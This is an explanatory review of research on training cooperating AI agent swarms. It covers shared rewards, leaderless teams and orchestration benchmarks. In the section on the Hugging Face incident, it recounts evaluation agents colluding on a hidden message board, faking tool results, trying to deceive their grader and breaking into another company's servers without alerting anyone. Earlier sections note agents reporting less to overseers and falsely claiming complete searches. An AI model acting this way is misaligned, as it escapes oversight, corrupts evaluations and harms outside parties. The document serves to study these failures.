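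Every token receives the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it, without any estimate of individual contributions. A time limit encourages the agents to work in parallel, much as the limit on critical steps did for K2.5. After 200 updates, the average score on 16 held-out tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This is the strongest evidence so far that joint training can work without solving credit assignment, the problem that led Moonshot to freeze its subagents.

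The organisation's own contribution is less clear. On IMO-ProofBench-Advanced, a test of mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists. The average gain across the 16 tests was 3.6 points, with no benefit on coding. When a single agent could use as many tokens as the organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight independent attempts, with a selector choosing among the answers, also reached similar scores. The organisation's main advantage was speed. It took about a third of the single agent's estimated time and just over half that of the independent attempts.

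Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, object that Avalon-M1 was never compared with a single-agent model trained on a matching budget, so the results do not show that coordination helped. The objection is fair, but training seemed to make the model better at using the organisation. The same scaffold lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of the 16 tests, and one of them, Nemotron 3 Super, shares a base model with Avalon-M1.

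The agents also changed how they organised themselves. The share of runs that included a peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, roles that lead other specialists grew from about 1% to 11% of hires. Planning therefore spread beyond the chief executive's context, although all the agents still used the same weights.

In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the organisation, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

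### What a shared reward changes

If the subagents are frozen, they can improve only when the parent writes better instructions. Training the subagents too lets them learn to meet needs that the instructions leave out. For example, if runs succeed more often when subagents quote the sentence that gives a founding year, training makes quoting more common, even if no parent asks for it.

Joint training also brings back the risk of instability that Moonshot avoided by freezing its subagents. The joint methods include measures that should limit that risk. Zarov and colleagues use large batches and raise the time limit gradually. Gandhi and colleagues give each level of the tree equal weight, so that hundreds of subagents do not count for more than a few parents. But Xu and colleagues did not test Mosaic against a version with frozen subagents, so their results can't show whether the benefits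 of joint training outweigh the instability.

With a shared reward, the habits a subagent learns also depend on how the other agents behave. If parents usually catch a subagent's mistake, such as a wrong founding year, the runs succeed and the careless subagent is rewarded too. A parent that gets better at checking could make its subagents less careful. Someone reading the trace of a later failure would see a subagent misread a page, but not that the habit survived training because earlier parents kept correcting the errors.

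When the parent and subagents are trained together, developers cannot tell from a rising score which of them improved. They could investigate by mixing checkpoints from before and after training, pairing the trained parent with untrained subagents and the untrained parent with trained subagents, then comparing both teams with the fully trained and fully untrained ones. If the trained subagents did well only under the trained parent, the two had probably adapted to each other, and the improvement could not be attributed to either alone.

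## Swarms that learn to organise without a leader

In Mosaic and Avalon-M1, all the agents share one set of weights, but one of them is in charge. s³, a training method from November 2026, has no orchestrator. Jha and colleagues start N copies of one model at the same time and give them all the same task. The copies have no roles and don't take turns. The aim is to find out whether they can learn to divide the work, and whether they then beat N agents that never talk to each other.

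### Two messaging tools and one score

Each agent has its own context, its own copy of the task and a working budget of 8,192 tokens. Agents can't see each other's reasoning or tool results, so they can share discoveries only by messaging. The `message` tool sends text to one teammate or to all of them, and `read_messages` returns whatever the agent has not yet read. The scaffold only notifies recipients that a message is waiting, and each recipient decides whether to read it.

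Agents generate at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and the scaffold delivers these notices in between, so an agent can learn of a discovery while it is still working. The scaffold also gives the agents random names in every attempt, to stop the model from learning a convention such as "agent_1 goes first". The human-written guidance in the prompt suggests useful kinds of messages, but also states that no agent has an assigned role and that working alone is allowed.

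The team succeeds if at least one agent reaches the right answer, and all its members share one reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - \lambda \min\left(1, \frac{\text{tokens used}}{NL}\right)\right)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $L$ is the token budget of each agent, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A team that succeeds using half of its combined token budget scores 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and one that succeeds using all of it scores 0.75. A team that fails scores 0 no matter how few tokens it uses, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

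The reward depends on the team's best result. Jha and colleagues rejected a sum over the agents because it would reward a team merely for being large. They rejected an average because it would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer.

Training applies GRPO to whole teams rather than single attempts. It compares eight independent teams on the same problem and assigns each team's advantage to every token its members write.

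This method relies on comparing teams and, like broadcasting in Mosaic, does not try to work out which agent helped. If a habit is equally common in winning and losing teams, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel out. A habit that is more common in winning teams becomes more likely. But the signal gets noisier as teams grow, because each agent accounts for a smaller share of the result.

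Once all eight teams succeed, their scores differ only because of token use. If four use a quarter of their token budget and four use half, they score 0.9375 and 0.875, and their advantages are +1 and −1. A small reduction in token use then has as much influence as the difference between success and failure had before.

### Why the two tasks scale differently

In the first task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team has to return all the numbers in ascending order. Sorting them is easy, but getting every number to one agent is hard, because that agent has to wait for all its teammates and avoid counting a repeated message twice.

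Suppose that each transfer of a number, including sending, reading and recording it, succeeds independently with probability $q$. One agent needs $N - 1$ successful transfers, so it has everything with probability $q^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ agents may submit the list, so the team's chance of success is at most $N$ times as high:

$$P_{\text{pool}} \le \min(1, N q^{N-1})$$

The second task is to find the exit from a maze of 391 rooms, which branches like a tree and has 27 end rooms. One of these is the exit. The shortest route takes 30 moves and a complete search up to 780, usually more than one agent can afford. All the agents start from the same room, each in its own copy of the maze, and any of them can find the exit alone. If each does so with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent agents succeeds is:

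$$P_{\text{search}} = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

| Agents | Pooling numbers, upper bound for q = 0.7 | Independent search, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

In a team of sixteen, $q$ would have to be about 0.993 for a given agent to have every number 90% of the time. Adding agents therefore hurts in the first task unless communication is almost perfect. In the maze, more agents help even if they never communicate, so messages are worthwhile only if they improve on what the same number of agents would achieve without them.

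Jha and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters for the numbers and one with 1.7 billion for the maze. They trained both in teams of four for 200 updates, then tested teams of up to sixteen without further training. Each test used 32 new problems, with six attempts at each.

### How the agents learned to share numbers

With four agents, the untrained model solved 1.6% of the number problems and the model trained with s³ solved 93.2%. A control trained to imitate its own successful teams solved 34.9% with the same number of attempts. With eight agents, s³ solved about 55% and the imitating control about 2%. With twelve, s³ led by 18 points, and with sixteen every method did poorly. The advantage at eight agents is impressive, but it does not show an advantage over best-of-N, because an agent that knows only its own number cannot succeed alone.

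At the start of training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others exchanged direct messages. In a few teams, each agent happened to broadcast its number exactly once. Their success rate was about 30 percentage points higher than that of the teams exchanging direct messages, on the same problem with the same weights, so training reinforced this approach. By the end, about 80% of teams used it. Agents also learned to send before reading, and the share that opened their inbox first fell from 20% to 0.4%. Successful teams needed only a few percent of their token budget.

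The prompt included an example broadcast in which an agent announces the number forty-two. When agents misstated their own number, they wrote forty-two in a quarter of the cases, while the next most common value accounted for 4%. This error can be traced to the human-written example. In most of the failures that remained under s³, an agent had received every number but put a wrong one in its answer.

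### What happened under individual rewards

Jha and colleagues also trained a version in which each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct. It solved 12.5% of the problems. An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so the agent gains nothing under this reward by sending it. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, versus 1.8% for agents that did, but the silent agents' teams did worse. More and more agents waited to hear from the others first. In about three quarters of the failed teams, at least one agent never sent anything.

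The silent agents' reasoning contains almost no sign of this incentive. They mentioned reward or credit in about 1% of their turns and planned to send their number in 47%. The prompt was the same in both versions, so it told even these agents that everyone shared one reward. Their silence often followed an interruption. When a notice interrupted an agent's first stretch of thinking, the agent tended to turn to its inbox and never return to its own number. Of the agents interrupted this way, 54% sent nothing, compared with 16% of the others.

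Comparing the two training runs suggests that the reward is the cause, since agents trained under s³ learned to send their number before any notice could arrive. Someone reading only one of these traces would see an agent that got distracted.

### Hugging Face's small reproduction

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), the first post in a series on multi-agent systems, repeats the number task with four agents and the same 0.6-billion-parameter model. The example takes about five hours on two H200 GPUs and costs roughly $50. According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, average success rose from 6.6% over the first five of 75 updates to 82.3% over the last five. Each team's token use fell from about 13,000 to about 8,000.

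An untrained team that made eight attempts at each problem solved 37.5% of the problems and used about 103,000 tokens. The formula for independent search predicts a similar rate of 42%, given a 6.6% chance of success per attempt. Here training improved results far more than repetition did, and the trained team used less than a tenth as many tokens.

The 82.3% is an average from training, so it can't be compared directly with a test on new problems. But the final checkpoint also solved 26 of 32 held-out problems, or 81%, which suggests that the model had learned a general way to share numbers. A separate run with TRL, Hugging Face's training library, reached 60.9% on held-out problems after 50 updates.

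Jha and colleagues trained each version of their system only once, a limitation they acknowledge, so the reproduction makes it less likely that the result on the number task came from a lucky run. The reproduction did not cover the maze task, which provides the only comparison with best-of-N.

### Dividing the maze

For a fair comparison with the team in the maze, Jha and colleagues used a model that trained alone and then searched in N independent copies. It had the same problems, the same number of agent attempts per update and the same token budget per agent as the team. Before this training, both the team and the solo model learned to imitate explorers controlled by an ordinary program, which searched smaller mazes. The explorers in the team's examples claimed branches and reported dead ends to each other, while those in the solo model's examples searched without messages.

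| Agents in the test | s³'s lead over best-of-N, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The lead is largest with four agents, but after a correction for multiple comparisons it is statistically significant with six agents and not with four. With eight or more agents, independent search succeeds so often that communication can add little. The negative result for a single agent suggests that training in a team made the model somewhat worse at searching alone.

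Removing parts of the method shows where the lead came from. All the figures below are for four agents.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best-of-4 | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| s³ without the demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Trained alone without the demonstrations, best-of-4 | 12.0% | 15.1% |

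Messages clearly helped, but probably by less than the 19-point gap between s³ and the silent team. The silent team did worse than four agents that had trained alone. Its members tended to take the first door on the list, so they often searched the same branch, while the agents trained alone spread out by chance. The s³ team's lead over those agents was about half as large.

The shared reward made no detectable difference in the maze. An agent can use its teammates' reports to find the exit itself, so individual rewards give it no reason to stay silent. The demonstrations mattered most, since without them the s³ team did no better than best-of-4. Reinforcement learning improved a way of dividing the search that a program had shown the model, but did not find an equally good one from scratch.

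Jha and colleagues describe the trained agents as taking on complementary roles. In the maze, an agent's role is to search a branch it has claimed, and the claim lasts until the search is done. In the number task, the agents hardly specialise, since they all learn to do the same thing. The setting allowed a team to create a leader, but in the number task all the agents contributed almost equally.

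Claims and reports also leave a readable record of some failures. Agents that had visited every room of a branch never reported it empty by mistake. But when an agent reported a branch empty after seeing at most half of it, the exit was there 13% of the time, and in most of these false reports the agent claimed to have checked every door. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams. An investigator can identify a false report by comparing it with the sender's moves, but training can't distinguish it from a true one when the team finds the exit anyway.

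### Agents that bid for the next move

Each agent in a leaderless team can also have its own weights. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three such agents for each task. For example, in the game Minecraft, a Logger, a Miner and a Smith cooperate to make an iron pickaxe. Before every move, each agent bids a number for the right to act, and the highest bidder makes the move.

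The bids also divide the credit. An agent keeps the fraction $1 - b$ of the value that reaches it, where $b$ is its winning bid, and passes the rest to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a run has three moves and a reward of 10 arrives at the end:

| Move | Agent | Bid | Value received | Kept | Passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Smith | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Miner | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
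| 1 | Logger | 0.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4, discarded |

A high bid makes an agent more likely to act but gives more of the value to the agents whose earlier moves it builds on. Training compares the credit for each move with that agent's average credit and updates only that agent's weights.

Xu and colleagues teach the agents when to bid by restoring the game to an earlier moment, lowering the winner's bid so that the runner-up acts instead, and playing on to the end. They then train the winner to prefer whichever bid led to the higher total reward. This addresses the difficulty Zhang raised about training the decision to delegate, which is that a finished run does not show what would have happened otherwise. The method requires an environment that can return to an exact earlier state, which a game can do but a live website usually can't. Despite the market format, the agents learn to bid for the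 good of the team.

In new Minecraft worlds, the three agents averaged a reward of 41.5, compared with 20.3 for a single model trained with the same amount of computing. On a set of research questions, they answered 21% correctly, while the single model answered 9%. The three agents together have three times as many weights, so more capacity could explain some of the gain.

Further tests in Minecraft give better evidence that the bidding itself helps. When the same trained agents took turns instead, their reward fell to 23.8, and the best of the other coordination methods reached 25.4. This comparison favours bidding because the agents had adapted to it, but agents trained with fixed turns from the start did even worse, at about 15.

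Xu and colleagues also combined the trained and untrained versions of each skill. Mixing checkpoints in a similar way would help to explain joint training of parents and subagents.

| | Untrained actions | Trained actions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained bidding | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Trained bidding | 21.5 | 41.5 |

Training only the bids adds 6.1 points, training only the actions adds 11.8, and training both adds 26.1. About 8 points seem to come from training the two together. This estimate is very uncertain because each score has a standard error of 4 to 6 points, but a developer could use the same kind of test to measure such an effect.

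### No leader is not the same as many policies

The number of agents in charge and the number of policies are separate matters:

| | One set of weights | Several sets of weights |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in charge | Avalon-M1 | The Conductor and its workers |
| No agent in charge | s³ | The bidding agents |

In s³, each agent plans its own part, so stopping one doesn't stop the planning. But all the agents share the same weights, which produce every claim, report and decision to stay silent, so a bad habit can affect the whole team at once.

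In the maze, teams of four agents had no leader and could message each other freely. When they trained without demonstrations, the agents took the first door on the list in 99.9% of first moves. The teams found the exit in 28% of the mazes where it lay behind that door and in 0.3% of those where it lay behind the third. Because the agents almost always chose the same door, four were hardly better than one at the first and most important decision of the search.

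Sharing a policy also has advantages. Agents can read each other's claims because they all write them in the same format, and Jha and colleagues could add agents without training them separately.

The bidding agents come closer to being many independent policies, because a bad habit that the Logger learns stays in its own weights. Their independence is still limited. People chose the specialities in advance. In a robot navigation task, for example, one agent can only turn, another can only move forward, and the third decides when to stop. All three also learn from the same team reward. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the Minecraft team to twelve agents, they used four copies of each specialist, so the team still had only three policies.

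Those copies made the team less dependent on any one agent. When each agent was unavailable 90% of the time, the team of twelve still earned about 33 points and the team of three about 19. The copies protect against missing agents but not against a fault in the Miner's weights, because all four Miners use the same weights.

### How far the toy tasks carry

The number task and the maze show that one policy can learn to coordinate several agents without a leader, at least on a small scale. They are also well suited to finding causes, because the programs record which agent held which number and where the exit was. This let the researchers classify thousands of failures and compare rewards under otherwise similar conditions. Few of the larger trained systems have been tested against a solo model matched this carefully.

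The same simplicity limits how far the results apply to practical work. A programmer could write the ideal method for the number task in a few lines, whereas the best way to divide a research question is rarely known in advance. Reaching the exit also confirms success in the maze, but research often lacks such a clear check. If six leaderless agents shared the list of 60 companies and one broadcast a wrong founding year, the mistake would go unnoticed unless another agent looked up the year again. The reward's penalty for using tokens might discourage this, since the second search would gain nothing whenever the first answer was right.

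Much larger models now cooperate without assigned leaders. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. The small experiments make it plausible that such training produces cooperation, but they can't show how much of the larger models' behaviour came from it.

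## OpenAI's cooperating agents and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI encourages agents in a shared environment to reach objectives together, Understanding AI reports. In interviews in September 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called multi-agent behaviour very difficult to train. OpenAI had taught its earlier reasoning models to think alone, so messages from other agents distracted them, and they seemed to prefer working alone. Moonshot's orchestrator had also tended to work alone, and message notices had distracted some of the agents that Jha and colleagues trained. Brown mainly credited more general and powerful models with overcoming the difficulty, and did not say what else OpenAI had changed.

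OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it trains its frontier models to communicate through a dedicated collaboration tool. The tool lets a model start a small number of subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information with them. OpenAI's training therefore targets coordination for at least some models, which Zhang could not determine from public material in May.

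Neither Brown's reported remarks nor the technical report explains what tasks the agents train on, whether they all run on the weights being trained, or how OpenAI divides the reward among them. So we can't tell whether OpenAI's method is closer to Moonshot's, which trains only the orchestrator, or to s³, which gives one score to a team of equal agents.

### An evaluation with impossible tasks

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can use a particular flaw in a program to break into it. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation.

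Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had met on an improvised message board on an internal service meant only to supply software. By the end of 13 July, the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

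Many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw the agent must use cannot give it the access it needs. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An agent called PHASEONE10841, which had an impossible task, started the main board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours, they had also worked out the secret strings that ExploitGym accepts as proof of a break-in, without breaking into anything. They had read the paper that describes the test, so they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive this grader,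 but OpenAI did not use one. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have scored full marks by simply submitting the strings.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor noted in its reasoning that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, and it decided to build a way to delegate. It gave other agents hundreds of assignments, most of them in three lines of research: swapping the programs they had to attack for easier ones, altering their transcripts, and tampering with the grading.

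The successor wrote about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

The successor could only post requests to agents that already had their own tasks, and it needed them to agree. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, by contrast, could create its own subagents.

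Some agents agreed at considerable risk, because learning how the grading worked required running experiments during their own grading, which could make them fail. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One volunteer, with technical help from several others, sent back the beginning of the command that starts the grader. A lone agent could not have learned anything this way, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but agreed to take part after others pressed it.

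The agents also made rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, ask others to wait, or veto a plan. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected.

Other cases went worse. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal, then went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work even though it had asked them to hold off. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one of them acted on a signature without checking it. Unlike Cursor's swarm, which needed people to supply its rules, these agents invented their own within days,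 but they did not follow them reliably.

### Several leaders and no complete plan

Agents usually came to lead because they had information that others needed, or a large budget with which to use it.

| Agent | What it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | The first message on the main board | Shared its early research, then handed it over |
| Its successor | The founder's notes and a much larger budget | Assigned research on deceiving the grader |
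| 38148c | The first access to Hugging Face's data | Posted its discoveries for everyone |
| MARB051 | Early news of that access | Dropped another project and made a place on the board to organise the attack |
| JAN183411 | Deeper access to Hugging Face's servers | Coordinated the attack and assigned agents to parts of it |

The successor sent some assignments during the attack but was not one of its main coordinators. It was trying to find a link between Hugging Face and the programs in ExploitGym, and seemed to give up when other agents found none. The newsletter Pathways AI similarly describes a swarm with several leaders, which emerged almost entirely from the information the agents came across and shared.

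Wijk and colleagues identify no agent that held the whole plan. Each coordinator had only part of it in context, and the board had grown too large to read in full. By the evening of 9 July, a bare list of its top-level entries, many of them fragments of files, came to 14 megabytes, or millions of tokens. Even the founder misunderstood what it had started, concluding that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

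Most agents seem to have joined the attack without orders. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the grader, or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions or the records of other runs;
- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share;
- 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour;
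- 21 wanted to help other agents.

When the analysis allowed only one main motive per agent, about 60% were labeled as trying to understand the grader and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. The two motives overlap, because the record of another run might show both an answer and how the grader had treated it. The percentages are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

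Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. But when an agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Three to six agents considered alerting people to what was happening, but none did.

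Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process stopped them but could not identify it. The attack then lost momentum. The loss of the coordinators may not have been the cause, because many other agents had stopped too, and the attack had produced little that helped agents deceive the grader. On 13 July, an agent called CDA23 was coordinating much of the remaining work, so the swarm could replace at least some of its coordinators.

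### What the investigators could trace

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

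Wijk and colleagues then needed three visits to OpenAI, six days in all, to obtain and analyse a nearly complete record.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not known at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of the activity on the board |

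Because the record was incomplete, they misunderstood who was in charge. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the successor, which had organised much of the research.

With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 and an author for six more. They could also trace how the use of personal mailboxes spread. Two agents set up mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without knowing of each other. Nobody wrote to the first, but the second came into use and others followed. One transcript shows an agent inspecting such a mailbox and deciding to copy it.

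The transcripts are not fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had faked the result of at least one tool call to test ways of fooling the grader. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, unless OpenAI means different logs.

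Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of subagents. They used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The analysis agents also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis, but are not confident that they would have detected them.

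They also could not tell how much the coordination helped. The agents ran experiments that a single agent could not have run, but by 13 July they had found no general way to deceive the grader they imagined. Some of their organising may have distracted them.

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also removed some details of the research model's training from the published report, and the investigators could not run the model because OpenAI had shut it down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes an earlier, broader proposal by METR, under which investigators would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

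### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI confirms that it had trained the research model for multi-agent collaboration and persistence. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models with the collaboration tool, so GPT-5.6 Sol had probably received some multi-agent training too, though OpenAI does not say this about Sol specifically in the technical report.

In ExploitGym, however, each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels, even without the official tool. In May, for example, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI thinks its models had learned from the official tool that cooperation is useful, so they cooperated through any channel they could find.

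Outcome rewards can strengthen the habit of getting answers from other agents, because an agent that does this may score as well as one that works the answer out itself. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

This is the best evidence that training mattered, but it comes from OpenAI's own analysis and has no control group. A similar model trained without the collaboration tool might have learned the same habit from broken tasks and a shared service.

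Shared weights probably made cooperation easier. Agents often understood messages that seem too terse to make sense on their own, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But identical weights are not enough to produce cooperation, as the untrained teams in Jha and colleagues' number task showed. Agents also did not need identical weights to take part, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used the board alongside those running on the research model. But both models come from the same company and may have learned similar habits.

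The effect of the impossible tasks is easier to isolate. Agents given solvable tasks and agents given impossible ones ran on the same models, so neither training nor shared weights can explain why unsolved tasks dominated the board. OpenAI also found that agents took part more often when it let them reason for longer, which gave them more time to look for alternatives.

Pressure from the evaluation explains why agents looked for help and tried to cheat, but not why they shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, or why they risked their own runs for others. An agent concerned only with its own score could have read the board without posting, as the individually rewarded agents increasingly did in the number task. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Training with a shared reward could produce this cooperation, but it is unknown whether OpenAI used one.

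Written instructions and the scaffold also affect how such agents behave. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the scaffold and system prompt of its Codex product instead of the short, generic prompts it uses for research models. With this setup, the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. These tests measured break-ins, so they do not show whether the agents would also have cooperated less.

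OpenAI could separate the effects of training from those of shared weights by repeating the evaluation in a properly isolated environment, using checkpoints from before and after the collaboration training and teams that mix different models. Until someone does, the most plausible account is that agents turned to the board because their tasks were impossible, and that multi-agent training inclined them to cooperate there.

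### Ten thousand agents on a mathematical problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a much larger swarm, this one set up deliberately, had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for a few days, using a model that OpenAI has not released.

According to Understanding AI, Brown credited the breakthrough to a very powerful model and would not attribute even 10% of it to the multi-agent approach. He also had no evidence that the work needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because of the cost. Such a result would fit the diminishing returns that others have found in large teams.

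Brown's figure is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and it is unclear exactly what the credit is for. If a single agent would eventually have found the proof, as Understanding AI suggests he may have meant, the swarm mainly saved time. OpenAI could test this by giving one agent far longer to work on the problem. It could also run 10,000 agents that cannot communicate, to see whether exchanging messages helped or one of so many attempts would have succeeded anyway.

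The proof is best treated as OpenAI's claim until mathematicians outside the company confirm it. Confirmation would show that the proof is correct, but not how much the other 9,999 agents helped to find it.

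## How well models orchestrate, and what extra agents buy

A swarm's score depends on how well the orchestrator divides the work, how capable the subagents are, and how much computing they use. *SwarmBench* is designed to measure the orchestrator's contribution separately. Ten models each serve as orchestrator, with the same scaffold and the same six smaller models available as subagents. The orchestrator may not use tools or answer by itself, and the scaffold hides part of the task from it, so it has to delegate.

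### A test in which the orchestrator can only delegate

SwarmBench has eight tasks with 50 problems each, grouped by the skill they mainly test:

- splitting the work: hard competition mathematics, downloading the right versions of about eleven files from among similar decoys, and answering questions about more than 24 documents;
- creating and instructing subagents: reviewing a scientific paper from several angles, finding the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt in which the main agent sends scouts and carriers across a hidden map;
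- merging results: writing a long survey article, and wide searches much like the list of 60 companies.

| Orchestrator | Average, all eight tasks | Mathematics | File downloads | Software failures | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 7.1 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
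| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 did best on six of the eight tasks. Kimi K2.5 came ninth of ten, despite being trained as an orchestrator. It kept more subagents running at once than any other model, which Moonshot's training encouraged, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer.

K2.5's wide-search score is especially low given that Moonshot had reported 79.0 for its own swarm on the test that supplied these questions. Orchestration alone can hardly explain the gap, because even GPT-5.4 scored only 38.7. K2.5 had learned to direct earlier copies of itself, but in SwarmBench it had to direct smaller models from several companies through an unfamiliar scaffold. What it learned may not carry over well to a different team, though the result doesn't show that Moonshot's training failed.

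SwarmBench doesn't perfectly isolate orchestration skill. Qwen3-30B was the weakest orchestrator overall but scored 69.0 on mathematics, where none of the subagent models scored above 31.6 alone. The orchestrator sees most of each mathematics problem, so Qwen3-30B may have solved some itself and passed the solutions to its subagents as instructions.

To find out where orchestrators go wrong, the researchers had a language model grade how well each one split the task, delegated the parts and merged the results. Merging got the lowest grades, particularly in survey writing and wide search, and weaker models did worst at it. The grades are only a rough guide, since their correlations with a human's grades ranged from 0.68 to 0.79.

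The benchmark provides less evidence about whether to orchestrate at all, because it never tests GPT-5.4 or the other large models working alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both roles, averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, although orchestrating lowered its scores on file downloads and software failures. The researchers also let a single Haiku agent keep revising its work until it had cost as much as the average swarm run. The swarm still did better on three of four tasks. In survey writing it scored 40.5, compared with 31.3 for the single agent with the larger budget and 26.2 for the one with the normal budget. But the swarm could also use five other models, so part of its lead may come from having a variety of models, as with the Conductor.

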